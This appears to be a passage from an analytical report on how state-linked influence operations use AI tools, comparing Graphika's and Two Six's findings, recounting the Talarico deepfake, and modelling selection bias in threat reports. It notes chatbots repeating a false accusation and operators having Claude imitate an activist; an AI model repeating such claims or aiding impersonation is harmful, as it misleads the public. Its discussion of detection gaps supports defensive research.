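| Spamouflage (pro-Chinese) | Video presenters whose lips and bodies moved out of step; grammatical errors in their scripts | AI-looking style; language errors |
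| Falsos Amigos (very likely Chinese) | An image prompt in a website's source code; flowery summaries full of emojis; a state broadcaster's logo on the thumbnails | Tool leftovers; AI-looking style; account behaviour |
| Shadow Play (pro-Chinese) | Synthetic voiceovers; comments that probably came from fake accounts | AI-looking style; account behaviour |
| Sneer Review (likely Chinese) | The same comments week after week, from accounts that took both sides | Account behaviour |
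| Operation Overload (pro-Russian) | Poor AI voiceovers on videos impersonating European officials | AI-looking style |
| Operation Undercut (pro-Russian) | AI-generated cartoons and altered videos of Moldova's president | AI-looking style |
| Celebrity impersonations (pro-Indian) | Cloned voices that did not sound like the celebrities | AI-looking style |

AI-looking style is the most common flaw, appearing in six of the nine campaigns. Language errors, the classic giveaway before AI, appear only in Spamouflage. The published material contains no security lapses, as one would expect, because operators reveal compromising details to chatbots rather than in public posts.

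The two cases with traces of AI tools differ in how visible those traces were. CopyCop left its prompts where any reader of the article could see them. Falsos Amigos was a set of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that republished articles from CGTN, China's state television network, in several languages while hiding their origin. Its operators had used OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to make a logo, and an image address in one site's source code still contained words from the request, including "vibrant and sleek logo design for a news website". Ordinary visitors would not have seen this, but a researcher who opened the code could. The operators were much less careful with the CGTN logo, which they left on some of the thumbnails.

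CopyCop is the best example of what Sadek and Fulde-Hardy mean by scale. Its language models copy, translate and edit stories from mainstream outlets. In 2025 its operators set up more than 200 new websites, exceeding the 167 that the earlier audit had found in the whole network. Many imitated media or political bodies in the United States, France and Canada, and others posed as fact-checkers writing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Checking every article on that many sites would take a large staff, so it is not surprising that some were published with prompts still in the text.

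Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say only that prompts appear "sometimes", so the number that got through is unknown. They did not score the material or count errors in any of the nine campaigns, so "low quality" is their professional judgement. They call the nine a representative sample, but they chose them from operations that somebody had already caught and recognised as using AI. A campaign whose AI-written text passed for human would not be on the list. Some of the examples are also old, with Spamouflage's AI news presenters and most of the information on Shadow Play dating from 2023. The review is good evidence that sloppy campaigns were still common in late 2025, but it does not measure change over time.

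Graphika also has a commercial interest in this subject. Its page for Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's work mentions that the company has briefed more than 60 government agencies, and it asks readers for their contact details in return for the full report. Graphika benefits when its customers are worried, so a finding that the fears were overstated runs somewhat against its interest. But it also benefits from looking good at catching influence operations, and the operations it can show off are the clumsy ones.

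### Three years of accounts on X

Two Six Technologies, an American national security contractor, trained machine-learning models to find what it calls inauthentic accounts on X, rather than starting from known campaigns. An account counts as inauthentic if it shares pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content, claims no link to either government, and either posts automatically or appears to belong to someone other than the person it presents. The models found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts of this kind for each country in each of the three years.

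Those accounts posted half as often in 2026 as in 2024. Their original posts did not get longer and the number of accounts did not rise much, so the team sees little sign that operators are using AI to flood the platform. The share of original posts with an image more than quadrupled for pro-Russian accounts and doubled for pro-Chinese ones. The median pro-Russian account used six languages in 2026, up from two in 2024, while pro-Chinese accounts used more English and less Chinese. Accounts on both sides posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would.

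Only some of these changes depend on better tools. Writing in six languages is expensive without machine translation, and the team thinks the accounts are probably using AI for it. But pausing a scheduled account overnight takes no AI, only someone who realises that posting around the clock looks suspicious. These pauses are therefore one of the better signs of operator learning in the public record.

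X's removal of automated accounts may also explain the change, because Two Six counted only accounts that persist over time. If X became better at catching accounts that post around the clock, the remaining accounts would look more human even if no operator had changed anything. The two explanations are hard to separate without data on the removed accounts, and both may be partly right.

The team reports an average precision of 86% (the share of flagged accounts that meet the definition) and an average recall of 83% (the share of accounts meeting the definition that the models flag). If the models flag 10,000 accounts, about 8,600 are genuine cases and 1,400 are mistakes, perhaps real people with strong opinions about Ukraine. The models would also miss about 1,800 genuine cases. These errors nearly cancel out, so the total number of accounts is probably about right. The findings about behaviour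 are a bit less certain, because the wrongly flagged accounts belong to people who really do sleep, and a rise in their share would look like operators becoming more careful. The recall figure is also limited, because the team can only test its models on accounts that somebody has managed to label correctly.

The study's limited scope matters more than these error rates. The team studied one platform and excluded accounts made to spread a single story, as well as deep-cover accounts that discuss only another country's politics and never mention Russia, China or Ukraine. It did not attribute any accounts to a government, and it deliberately included a broad mix so that no single network would drive the results. Some of the accounts may therefore have no sponsor.

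Nobody graded the quality of the posts either. An image can make a post better or worse, and the team's own examples include both. One pro-Russian account posted an obviously AI-generated cartoon attacking Ukraine. Another, blaming Ukraine for a strike on a civilian bus, posted a picture that looks plausible at first glance, but a genuine photograph shows a much less damaged bus. Only about 10% of the accounts' posts in 2026 contained original content, so the finding about images concerns a small part of their output. The team infers sophistication from these measurements, and it also has a product to promote. It offers its full report on request, and its company builds machine-learning detectors, so it benefits if operators are becoming too subtle for simpler methods.

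### How both can be true

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things. Graphika's analysts judged content, and nearly all of the flaws they found are visible or audible in a video, picture or article. Two Six mostly measured behaviour, such as how often accounts post and at what hours, which can look human even when the content is poor.

Graphika and Two Six also looked in different places. The growth in volume that Graphika describes is mainly in websites and videos, such as CopyCop's new sites and Shadow Play's YouTube channels, which a count of posts on X would miss. Operators could have halved their posting on X and moved the effort elsewhere. Operation Overload, for instance, also posts on Bluesky, Telegram and TikTok. Two Six takes the image statistic as a sign of better work, but it is roughly what one would expect if the accounts were posting more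 of the low-quality AI pictures that Graphika criticizes.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that the campaigns had little success with real audiences. Two Six likewise found that the typical account received one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts in all three years. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year with tens of thousands of followers, which averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post, still a poor result for accounts of that size. If better behaviour had made these accounts more persuasive, engagement should have improved somewhat by 2026, although the accounts may have been aiming only to avoid removal.

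A more recent case shows both patterns. In late October 2026, Graphika's *The #Americans* described three sets of activity on X linked to Spamouflage, in which accounts posed as American voters or spread divisive posts before the midterm elections. All three used older accounts with their own histories, which fits Two Six's finding that operators repurpose accounts instead of creating new ones. One was a Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers that had been dormant from 2022 to 2024. Graphika thinks operators bought, hijacked or otherwise took over the account. That gave them an audience most of Spamouflage's invented people never get, but they used the account to post both for and against Trump, and in support of the American Communist Party.

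All three sets also contained full-width punctuation, the wide commas and full stops that a Chinese-language keyboard produces. A chatbot asked for English would hardly ever write these, so the operators were probably typing at least some of the English themselves, although ChatGPT could have done it for them since late 2022. As with the Burke Institute's Telegram profile, the error suggests they were not using AI for part of the work.

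### How much of the material involves AI?

Platforms can see more than the posts themselves, and Meta's findings on AI have changed a good deal. In 2022 Meta removed a network that promoted Doppelgänger's fake outlets with what it called "crude ads and fake accounts". In 2023 it attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In December 2024, after a year of elections around the world, it found that AI's effect on them had been "modest and limited in scope", as Sadek and Fulde-Hardy note. By August 2026 every covert network in its report was using generative AI in some form.

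The last two findings are compatible, since one is about impact and the other about use. Together they suggest that operators went from patchy to routine use in less than two years without causing Meta much more trouble, at least in the networks it found. Meta also said that its image generator had refused 590,000 requests to generate images and election-related deepfakes of American politicians. That figure is weak evidence of state activity, because anyone can request such images for fun.

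The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, counts incidents instead of networks. The EEAS (2026) says that foreign manipulation reached more than 100 countries in 2025 and that its targets included over 100 individuals and close to 200 organisations. According to UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, the service recorded 540 incidents that year across about 10,500 social media channels and websites, and 27% of the incidents, or about 146, involved AI-generated text, synthetic audio or manipulated video.

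Beyond the Horizon's *EEAS FIMI Report Infographic* puts the growth in AI content at 259%. (FIMI, for foreign information manipulation and interference, is the EU's term, and it covers open propaganda as well as influence operations.) If the percentage refers to incidents that involved AI, there were only about 41 the year before. Some of the rise may come from analysts looking harder for AI. The EEAS also chooses which cases to investigate, so the 540 incidents are not a random sample. Ukraine was the main target.

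Meta finds AI in every network and the EU finds it in 27% of incidents, partly because they count different things. A network counts as using AI if it did so once, while an incident may be a single false story. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the EU's analysts mostly work from published material, and good AI text shows no sign of how it was made. CyberScoop reports that Recorded Future's analysts could not say definitively whether a machine had written the articles on Election Watch, a site that Doppelgänger ran before the 2024 US election, although the articles scored high on AI-detection tools and had some of the hallmarks of machine writing. The EU's 27% is therefore best read as a minimum, and it will become a worse guide to actual AI use as the models improve.

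Looking AI-generated is also becoming weaker evidence that a post belongs to an influence operation. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy cite AI Forensics, a European non-profit, which warned that 25% of TikTok's top search results contain synthetic images. An AI-generated cartoon from an unknown account might have stood out in 2023, but it is now ordinary on a platform like TikTok.

### Do readers mind?

Analysts are trained to notice stilted prose, but an operation's intended audience is not. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DCWeekly, one of the few cases where outsiders can compare the same operators' work with and without AI. DCWeekly was an early site in Dougan's network that posed as an American news outlet, and its operators started using AI tools partway through its run. Clemson University researchers and BBC journalists exposed it in December 2023.

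The Clemson team examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site began using AI. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that the site's output doubled. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in the team's survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as credible and persuasive as the earlier ones.

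The DCWeekly case is the strongest evidence that AI increased an operation's volume, because the site, its operators and presumably its purpose stayed the same. But it is one site with no comparison group, and the operators may have had other reasons to publish more that autumn. The study found that the articles remained as persuasive as before, not that they became more so. If DCWeekly worked the way CopyCop's later sites do, many of its articles were real journalism that a model had reworded, so readers would have had little to object to. Survey participants also read what researchers gave them, whereas the site had to attract its own readers.

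Given the study, Graphika's verdict seems a little harsh. The prompts CopyCop accidentally left in its articles are embarrassing, but a prompt in one article doesn't affect the others, and most readers see only one. For the operators, publishing twice as much at the same quality was an improvement, and a few ruined pages may have been acceptable. The prompts also help investigators, who can search for them and need to find only one.

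Poor-quality videos can still draw many views, as those from the Shadow Play network did. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, exposed the network in 2023. Its YouTube channels, at least 30 in all, had posted more than 4,500 video essays, mostly about how China was beating the United States in technology and trade. An AI voice read each script over stock pictures. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that the channels gained 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views, or nearly 27,000 per video. But they consider the network a failure because some of the videos had no comments and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts.

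Views without discussion may have been bought, or they may come from people who play the videos in the background and rarely comment. The pro-Indian celebrity channels have a similar pattern of rising view counts and few likes or comments. Outsiders cannot distinguish bought views from background viewing, so Shadow Play's reach may have been anywhere from trivial to larger than that of any campaign OpenAI had disrupted by then.

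A network that came to light in November 2026 raises the same problem with better technology. Steel and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal found at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts posting deepfakes about the trade war between the United States and Canada (*Stolen Faces*, 2026). The operators took videos of real influencers and used AI to replace their voices and match their lip movements to new scripts, which were often also written by AI. The accounts had posted 3,201 videos since 7 August, which had drawn 22.1 million views.

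Using real faces removes several of the flaws Graphika listed, because only the mouth and voice are synthetic. It also creates a new risk for the operators, because the influencers have followers who know them. The accounts averaged only about 11 videos each in 14 weeks. An operation can evidently publish a lot while each account posts infrequently, which is another way that Two Six's falling post counts and Graphika's rising volume could both be accurate. Steel's team concluded that the operators were almost certainly outside North America but named no state, and the operators may have been motivated by money.

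### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an X account posted two videos in which a young man falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting him in 2012. Talarico had taught at the school the man named, and the man was very likely a deepfake of a real former pupil. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports an estimate by Alethea, a threat intelligence company, that the videos got more than 850,000 views in the first 24 hours. X then suspended the account.

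Several people identified the fake in different ways. The simplest was to phone the former pupil it impersonated, as a reporter did the next day for Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). The man said that he was not the person in the video, that Talarico had been a great teacher who never touched him, and that the video was "very bad AI". He thought somebody had taken the pictures from his Facebook page. Lead Stories also ran both videos through Hive's AI detector, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Its reporter noticed that the lips did not quite match the sound, the blinking looked artificial, the voice was monotonous, and the body and background hardly moved.

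This evidence varies in strength. The detector's percentages are its own confidence scores, not a measured error rate. A newer video model may remove the flaws in the blinking and the lips. The man's denial would have discredited even a perfect video. Because the operators used a real pupil's identity, their story would survive a check of the school's records, but the real person could contradict it.

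Because none of this shows who made the videos, researchers looked at who had spread them. In *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026), an Associated Press story, Darren Linvill of Clemson says that accounts sharing the recent material had also shared earlier work by Storm-1516. Graphika attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence on 21 October, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, agreed. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, adds that somebody set up the posting account in September and waited a month to use it, and that 15 bots shared the video at once. If that is right, the operators prepared the posting account patiently but promoted the video carelessly.

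Two Six's models would probably have missed the main account because it existed to spread one story. This is a gap in the X data, which could miss operators' riskiest work if they do it through disposable accounts while becoming more careful with their permanent ones.

Storm-1516 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in October 2024. Researchers exposed that accusation too, and two years later the operation reused the plot, again with a supposed former student. Storm-1516 was also linked to a second video in the autumn of 2026, a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, a Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, which used the names and pictures of former staff. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called the newscast a "fairly low-tech fake". Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to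 vote* (2026) describes a wider and more ambitious campaign at the same time, which US intelligence attributes to Russia.

Better fakes of Talarico were possible. In March a Republican campaign committee published an openly labelled AI video of him, which an expert called hyper-realistic in a CNN report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. The comparison is not quite fair, because a Senate candidate appears in hours of public video, and Storm-1516 may have had little more than a private person's Facebook photographs. Still, the operators had seven more months of progress in video models to draw on, and the person they depicted thought the result was bad.

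The flaws in the lips and blinking did the videos little harm in the first day. Brandt, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, cites a test by NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online. Almost 24 hours after the videos appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when asked about it. The AI summary at the top of Google's search results also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the matter. People who learned of the accusation from these tools did not see the flaws in the videos.

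## How much do the public reports miss?

Investigators can describe only the operations they find, and careless operations are usually easier to find than careful ones. This selection bias makes operators look sloppier in the public record than they are. It also hides improvement, because operators who become careful tend to drop out of the record. It may partly explain why Graphika and Two Six Technologies disagree, since only Graphika started from campaigns that somebody had already caught.

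### What selection bias does to the numbers

Suppose that a share s of all operations is sloppy and the rest are careful. Investigators catch a sloppy operation with probability d1 and a careful one with probability d2. Out of all operations, they catch a fraction s·d1 that is sloppy and a fraction (1−s)·d2 that is careful. Anyone who reads the reports sees only those two groups, so:

observed sloppy share = s·d1 / (s·d1 + (1−s)·d2)

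Suppose there are 100 operations, half of them sloppy, and investigators catch sloppy operations at a rate of d1 = 0.6 and careful ones at d2 = 0.1. They catch 30 sloppy operations and 5 careful ones, so the sloppy share is 86% among reported cases when the true share is 50%. If the operators improve until only 20 operations are sloppy, investigators catch 12 sloppy operations and 8 careful ones, and the sloppy share of reported cases is 60%. The true share has fallen by more than half, but the reported share has fallen by less than a third. The number of reported cases has also fallen from 35 to 20, which could easily be mistaken for a decline in activity.

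These probabilities are invented for illustration, and real ones would be very hard to measure. Only their ratio affects the observed share, so 0.06 and 0.01 would give the same percentages from a tenth as many cases. But if the ratio changes over time, even the direction of a trend becomes unreliable.

| True sloppy share | d1 | d2 | Cases found per 100 operations | Observed sloppy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
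| 50% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 35 | 86% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 | 75% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 16 | 75% |

In the third row, investigators have become better at catching careful operations, so the observed share of sloppy ones falls from 86% to 75% even though no operator has changed anything. In the fourth row, investigators have become worse at catching careful operations, so the observed share is still 75% even though there are far fewer sloppy operations.

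The real ratio may well be lower than six to one. Mistakes expose an operation only if somebody is looking, and the Burke Institute's glaring mistakes went unreported for months because hardly anyone was. Ambitious operations also attract attention, even when they are careful.

The bias also differs by type of mistake, and the pattern depends on who is investigating. OpenAI works from what people type into ChatGPT, so its record is bound to overstate how common security lapses are. Clumsy phrasing in a published post should have much less effect on whether OpenAI finds the account, so its evidence on language errors is probably less distorted, at least for operators who use ChatGPT.

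### Fifteen months, eighteen months

Reports also arrive late. Somebody registered the Burke Institute's domain in February 2025, and OpenAI exposed the campaign on 25 August 2026, 18 months later. The site seems to have been empty until the autumn of 2025, but planning may have begun before the domain was registered. Šlerka reports that leaked documents show the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind Doppelgänger, planning influence operations as early as 2024. Radim Polčák, the vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno, learned that the institute claimed him as one of its experts only when journalists contacted him.

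OpenAI's report on the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines came about 15 months after the operation's first known article, in July 2025. There had been public signs before the report. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) points out that transparency information on the accounts of one "American" journalist, Ervin B. Hoskins, indicated activity from Iran. Meta removed his Instagram account in August 2026, two months before OpenAI published.

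If an operation that starts in December 2026 takes as long to surface as these two, the public will learn of it between March and June 2028. The record of recent years is therefore always incomplete. Recent operations probably also look sloppier now than they will later, because the record so far includes only the autumn 2026 operations that somebody caught within weeks and is missing any more patient ones there may have been. Graphika, for example, attributed Storm-1516's videos about James Talarico a day after they appeared.

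Two cases can't establish a typical delay, and both involved elaborate fronts, which may take longer to expose than a batch of fake comments. An analyst could partly correct for the delay by comparing operations begun in 2024 and 2025, counting only those that became public within 12 months of starting. Nobody can yet make that comparison for 2026.

### What the observers cannot see

The best view of an operation using open-weight models came from a mistake by one of its staff. The user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, had ChatGPT polish status reports on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. If the user had given those reports to a local model instead, OpenAI would have seen nothing.

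Those status reports also give a rough idea of how much goes unseen. According to one, the province had 300 operators, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. Another listed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, though fewer than 150 of the posts received more than 300 shares or comments. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts in the first few days, so platforms may be catching a good deal that never appears in a published report. The user may have inflated the figures to impress a superior, but even if they were greatly exaggerated, there would still be far more activity than the handful of posts that OpenAI could trace.

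Some of the work leaves no public trace. The user described filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, which only the platform would see. In a closed messaging group or private chat, the only outside observer may be the AI provider, and only if the operator uses one that monitors its users. Mina describes an Anthropic investigation, published in September 2026, in which an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the results in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, did not know they were dealing with an impersonation.

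Public reports also miss what happens on the services of providers that publish nothing. OpenAI could describe how the Burke Institute's operators promoted their website, but not which software had translated its articles. Brandt argues that AI companies should report regularly, as social media companies have learned to do. A fixed schedule would help with statistics as well as policy, because if a company publishes only when it has a case to report, outsiders cannot distinguish a half-year with little activity from one in which nobody wrote anything up.

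Public reports miss operations in small languages mainly because few people check text in them. Thousands of native speakers may see an odd phrase in English, and some of them work for research groups. The same mistake in Swahili or Armenian helps expose an operation only if a native reader notices it, suspects a foreign operator rather than a bad writer, and tells somebody who publishes. Machine translation has made it easy to operate in these languages, and monitoring has probably not kept up, so such operations are likely more common than they appear.

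### Fewer people watching

Several of the US government bodies that built the public record have closed. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse, and in April 2025 the department shut the smaller office that had replaced it. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That August the director of national intelligence announced plans to fold the work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt once led, into other offices.

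The effects reached the 2026 midterms. Four weeks before the vote, James Lindsay wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* that the second Trump administration had rolled back many of the protections that earlier administrations introduced. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites sources who describe weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners.

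Outside government, the Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped write the 2023 prediction about language models and influence campaigns, shrank to a few staff in June 2024. Researchers also lost access to data. Twitter stopped offering its data feed for free in 2023. In August 2024, Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public posts on Facebook and Instagram, with a library open to fewer people.

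AI companies, European agencies and newsrooms now publish threat reports, but these newer observers see different evidence from earlier ones. An AI company can see prompts, whereas a researcher with CrowdTangle could see which pages posted the same text at the same minute. This change would make security lapses more prominent in the record and account-behaviour errors less so, even if operators kept making both at the same rate. Losing government units could also reduce detection of careful operations the most, since uncovering them may take intelligence sources. That would move the record towards the fourth row of the table.

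### The finders' interests

Every publisher of threat reports has a reason to choose some cases over others. Graphika and Two Six sell detection services, and governments prefer to expose their rivals. OpenAI's position is more unusual, because it has reported on a campaign that targeted it. In June 2026 it described two Chinese clusters. One attacked data centres, which OpenAI needs, and the other belonged to a group that spread false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI rated the second Category One, but added that an operation against a private company in a strategically important industry "should raise concerns".

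OpenAI published the low rating even though it undercuts any suggestion of a serious threat, and nothing indicates that it invented the facts. This kind of interest is more likely to affect which cases a company writes up and at what length. OpenAI also benefits from publishing cases in which its investigators succeeded and AI made only a modest difference, and it has less reason to publicise accounts that it noticed only after two years. It doesn't say how many investigations it leaves unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters.

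### Leaks, filings and overlaps

Leaks are the best way to correct for what public reports miss, because they show work that nobody had caught. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), from the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, uses hacked correspondence between the Russian Presidential Administration and the Social Design Agency to describe a team of hundreds that has had more failures than successes. *Revealed* (Cristo, 2026) reports that another hack exposed the identities of hundreds of Western commentators whom a Doppelgänger news site had approached. Outsiders had been studying Doppelgänger since 2022, but the list became public only through the hack.

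Outsiders tend to find the parts of a campaign that anybody can check, and the agency's Israeli campaign is a particularly clear example. By July 2023, within months of its start, the security firm Cybereason had spotted forged copies of Israeli news sites. A fake Walla page used the address news.walla.com.co, while the real one ends in co.il. Three years later, *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) described the agency's own files, which also show sponsored articles in legitimate media, efforts to draw in influencers, rabbis and members of parliament, and a plan for fake expert centres. Some of the people involved may not have known who was behind the campaign. The Burke Institute's sponsor was unknown in August, but The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli "think tank" turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) reports that the agency planned to set up supposedly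 independent research centres abroad.

Leaks have a selection bias too, since organisations with poor security are more likely to be hacked. The people who write the leaked documents may also exaggerate their success. The agency kept a folder of its successes for the Presidential Administration, and it included a false story about a yacht belonging to Volodymyr Zelensky that John Mark Dougan's DCWeekly had also run. Dougan's private messages are better evidence. In *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) he complains to friends about his meagre earnings, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to impress a sponsor. Hackers also take sides. CRC's *An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026) describes how a group took over the Burke Institute's site in October and turned it into a spoof underwear catalogue.

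Legal documents are easier to trust. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) found that the thinktank's site had published 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, in nine days to influence chatbots. According to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026), US Justice Department filings show that Israel paid a company to run the site. Such filings mostly cover contractors who obey disclosure rules, and an operator in St Petersburg will not obey them. Criminal cases can also cover operators who ignore those rules. In 2023 US prosecutors accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents through fake accounts, and the ChatGPT user's status reports described many of the same methods two years later.

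Detectors that scan a whole platform, like Two Six's, should be less biased, but they are trained on accounts people have already identified, so they could miss a new kind of careful account entirely.

The last method comes from ecology. To estimate the size of an animal population, ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many marked animals are in a second catch. If one investigator finds 20 operations, another independently finds 15, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together they have found 29, so about 21 remain unseen.

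Public finds are rarely independent. Meta acted on the Burke Institute after OpenAI shared information, and CRC, The Insider and two other newsrooms published their follow-ups together, so half a dozen apparent finds trace back to one. Shared leads make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Selection bias has the same effect even when investigators share no leads. In the first row of the table, with 100 operations, two independent investigators would each find 35 and have 18.5 in common on average. That gives an estimate of about 66 operations instead of 100, because both tend to miss the careful ones. Estimating the careful group separately would solve the problem in principle, but the two investigators would share only one careful case for every 200 operations.

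A leak and earlier threat reports would make a better pair, because the hackers and the investigators used different clues. A researcher could list every operation in the Social Design Agency's files and count how many had already appeared in public before the hack, with separate counts for sloppy and careful operations. That would give rough values of d1 and d2 for one Russian contractor. There is already a small match on the Chinese side. The ChatGPT user's status reports mentioned a website that published dissidents' personal details, and OpenAI had exposed that site in May 2024.

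## How long did earlier tools take to be adopted and used well?

Operators have had capable chatbots only since late 2022, and public reports on their use arrive late and make operators look more careless than they are. Four earlier tools have a longer record: political bots, computer-generated faces, deepfake video and synthetic news presenters. For each tool, the dates to look for are when the public could get it, when a state-linked operation first used it, when its use became routine, and when (if ever) its telltale flaw stopped helping investigators.

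These dates are all approximate. The date of first use is when an investigator first caught someone using the tool, and operators may have started earlier. "Routine" means that a large share of known operations used the tool, but published figures for that share exist only for generated faces.

### Political bots

A political bot is an automated account that posts or shares political messages. Twitter opened in 2006 and soon let outside programs post to it, so anyone who could write a short script could have run a bot. The best-documented early case came five years later, in Russia. In December 2011, protesters who believed the parliamentary elections had been rigged gathered in Moscow's Triumfalnaya Square and used its name as a hashtag. Krebs on Security reported that pro-Kremlin tweets, apparently from countless bots, soon drowned them out.

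Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012), in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, reconstructed the attack from registration and login records. They counted 25,860 fraudulent accounts, which sent 440,793 tweets on 5 and 6 December, about a third of all tweets by participants in the targeted conversations. Almost all the accounts used email addresses from one Russian provider, mail.ru, and their names and addresses followed four patterns that real users' did not. Only 1% of the fraudulent accounts' logins came from Russia, compared with 56% for genuine participants, because the attackers connected through machines all over the world, many of them probably hacked. Experts quoted by Good Morning America pointed out that many of the accounts still had the egg that Twitter gave new users as a default profile picture.

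The attackers didn't have to build much themselves. Thomas and colleagues searched a year of mail.ru registrations for the four patterns and found roughly 975,000 matching accounts, of which the attack had used about 3%. They concluded that the attackers had probably bought their accounts from a wholesaler that also supplied ordinary spammers. The researchers kept the patterns secret so that the sellers could not correct them.

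The researchers never identified the attackers, so the only evidence that this was a state-linked operation is whom it helped. But the accounts' behavior may show learning. In May 2011, 4,215 of them posted attacks on a prominent anti-corruption blogger. They used no hashtags and had no genuine followers, so nobody would have seen the tweets. By December the same network was posting to hashtags that thousands of people were reading. The May tweets may have been a test, but if they were a serious attempt, the operators took about seven months to start posting where there was an audience.

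The Internet Research Agency is a firmer case because investigators know who ran the accounts. *Who Do You Think You're Fooling* analyzes nearly 4.9 million of the agency's Russian-language tweets and finds that the campaign peaked immediately after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. By the following spring, Russian Twitter users were posting screenshots of suspected bots under the hashtag #Kremlinbots. *Social Network Analysis Reveals Full Scale of Kremlin's Twitter Bot Campaign* (Alexander, 2015) started from those screenshots and found larger communities of accounts behind several of them. Routine use in Russia therefore dates from about 2014 or 2015, eight or nine years after the tool became available.

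For the rest of the world, the best record is the Oxford Internet Institute's yearly inventory of cyber troops, its term for government or party actors who manipulate opinion online. *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021) found them in 81 countries in 2020, up from 70 a year earlier. The number of countries where private firms ran such campaigns rose faster, from 9 in 2017 to 48 in 2020. The inventory starts from news articles, so some of the growth must come from journalists learning what to look for. It also includes parties campaigning at home, and many of its entries are not state influence operations against foreigners.

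Bradshaw and colleagues found automated accounts in 57 countries and accounts run by people, which they describe as increasingly common, in 79. The accounts run by people might use a little automation, but their operators also write comments and private messages. The counts cover everything identified from 2010 to 2020, so they can't show that bots declined. But they show that nearly every government or party involved had found people to run accounts by hand. This need not cost much. According to leaked documents that Bradshaw and colleagues cite, each person in Venezuela's disinformation teams could manage 23 accounts, so a "brigade" of 500 people could run as many as 11,500. The government rewarded participants with coupons for food and goods.

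In 2014–2017 the Internet Research Agency ran thousands of accounts to reach a mass audience. The network that Facebook removed in September 2020, and attributed to people associated with the agency, had just 13 Facebook accounts and two pages. *IRA Again*, by Nimmo, François and colleagues, describes how the operators set up a website called PeaceData, invented a few editors, and hired real freelance writers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Hiring native writers removed most of the language errors, but the operators still made some themselves, such as "reduse" in a new headline for a copied article.

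The new approach was not obviously a success. Facebook began its investigation after a tip from the FBI, and the network's combined following was about a twentieth of what a single agency account had built up by 2016. The operation was also still crude at times. On 19 May 2020 the Arabic page posted a story about energy exports that got eight likes. The next day it posted the same story again and got more than 9,600, presumably because somebody paid for them.

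Flaws like that have continued to expose accounts. Copied posts, bursts of activity and improbable numbers of likes exposed accounts in 2011 and in 2020, and Meta was still citing accounts that posted identical text in quick succession in August 2026. Operators who moved to careful, human-run accounts escaped this kind of detection but gave up most of the volume that made bots attractive.

### Generated faces

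Operators first replaced the default egg with stolen photographs of faces, but anyone can trace a stolen photograph with a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture elsewhere on the web. In 2019 a website called ThisPersonDoesNotExist began showing visitors a new, invented face each time they refreshed the page. *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), explains that the site used a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one neural network produces images and another compares them with real ones, until the second classifies the generated images as real.

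OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022) dates the underlying technique to 2014. Producing a good face with it took some expertise until 2019, when it became possible with one click.

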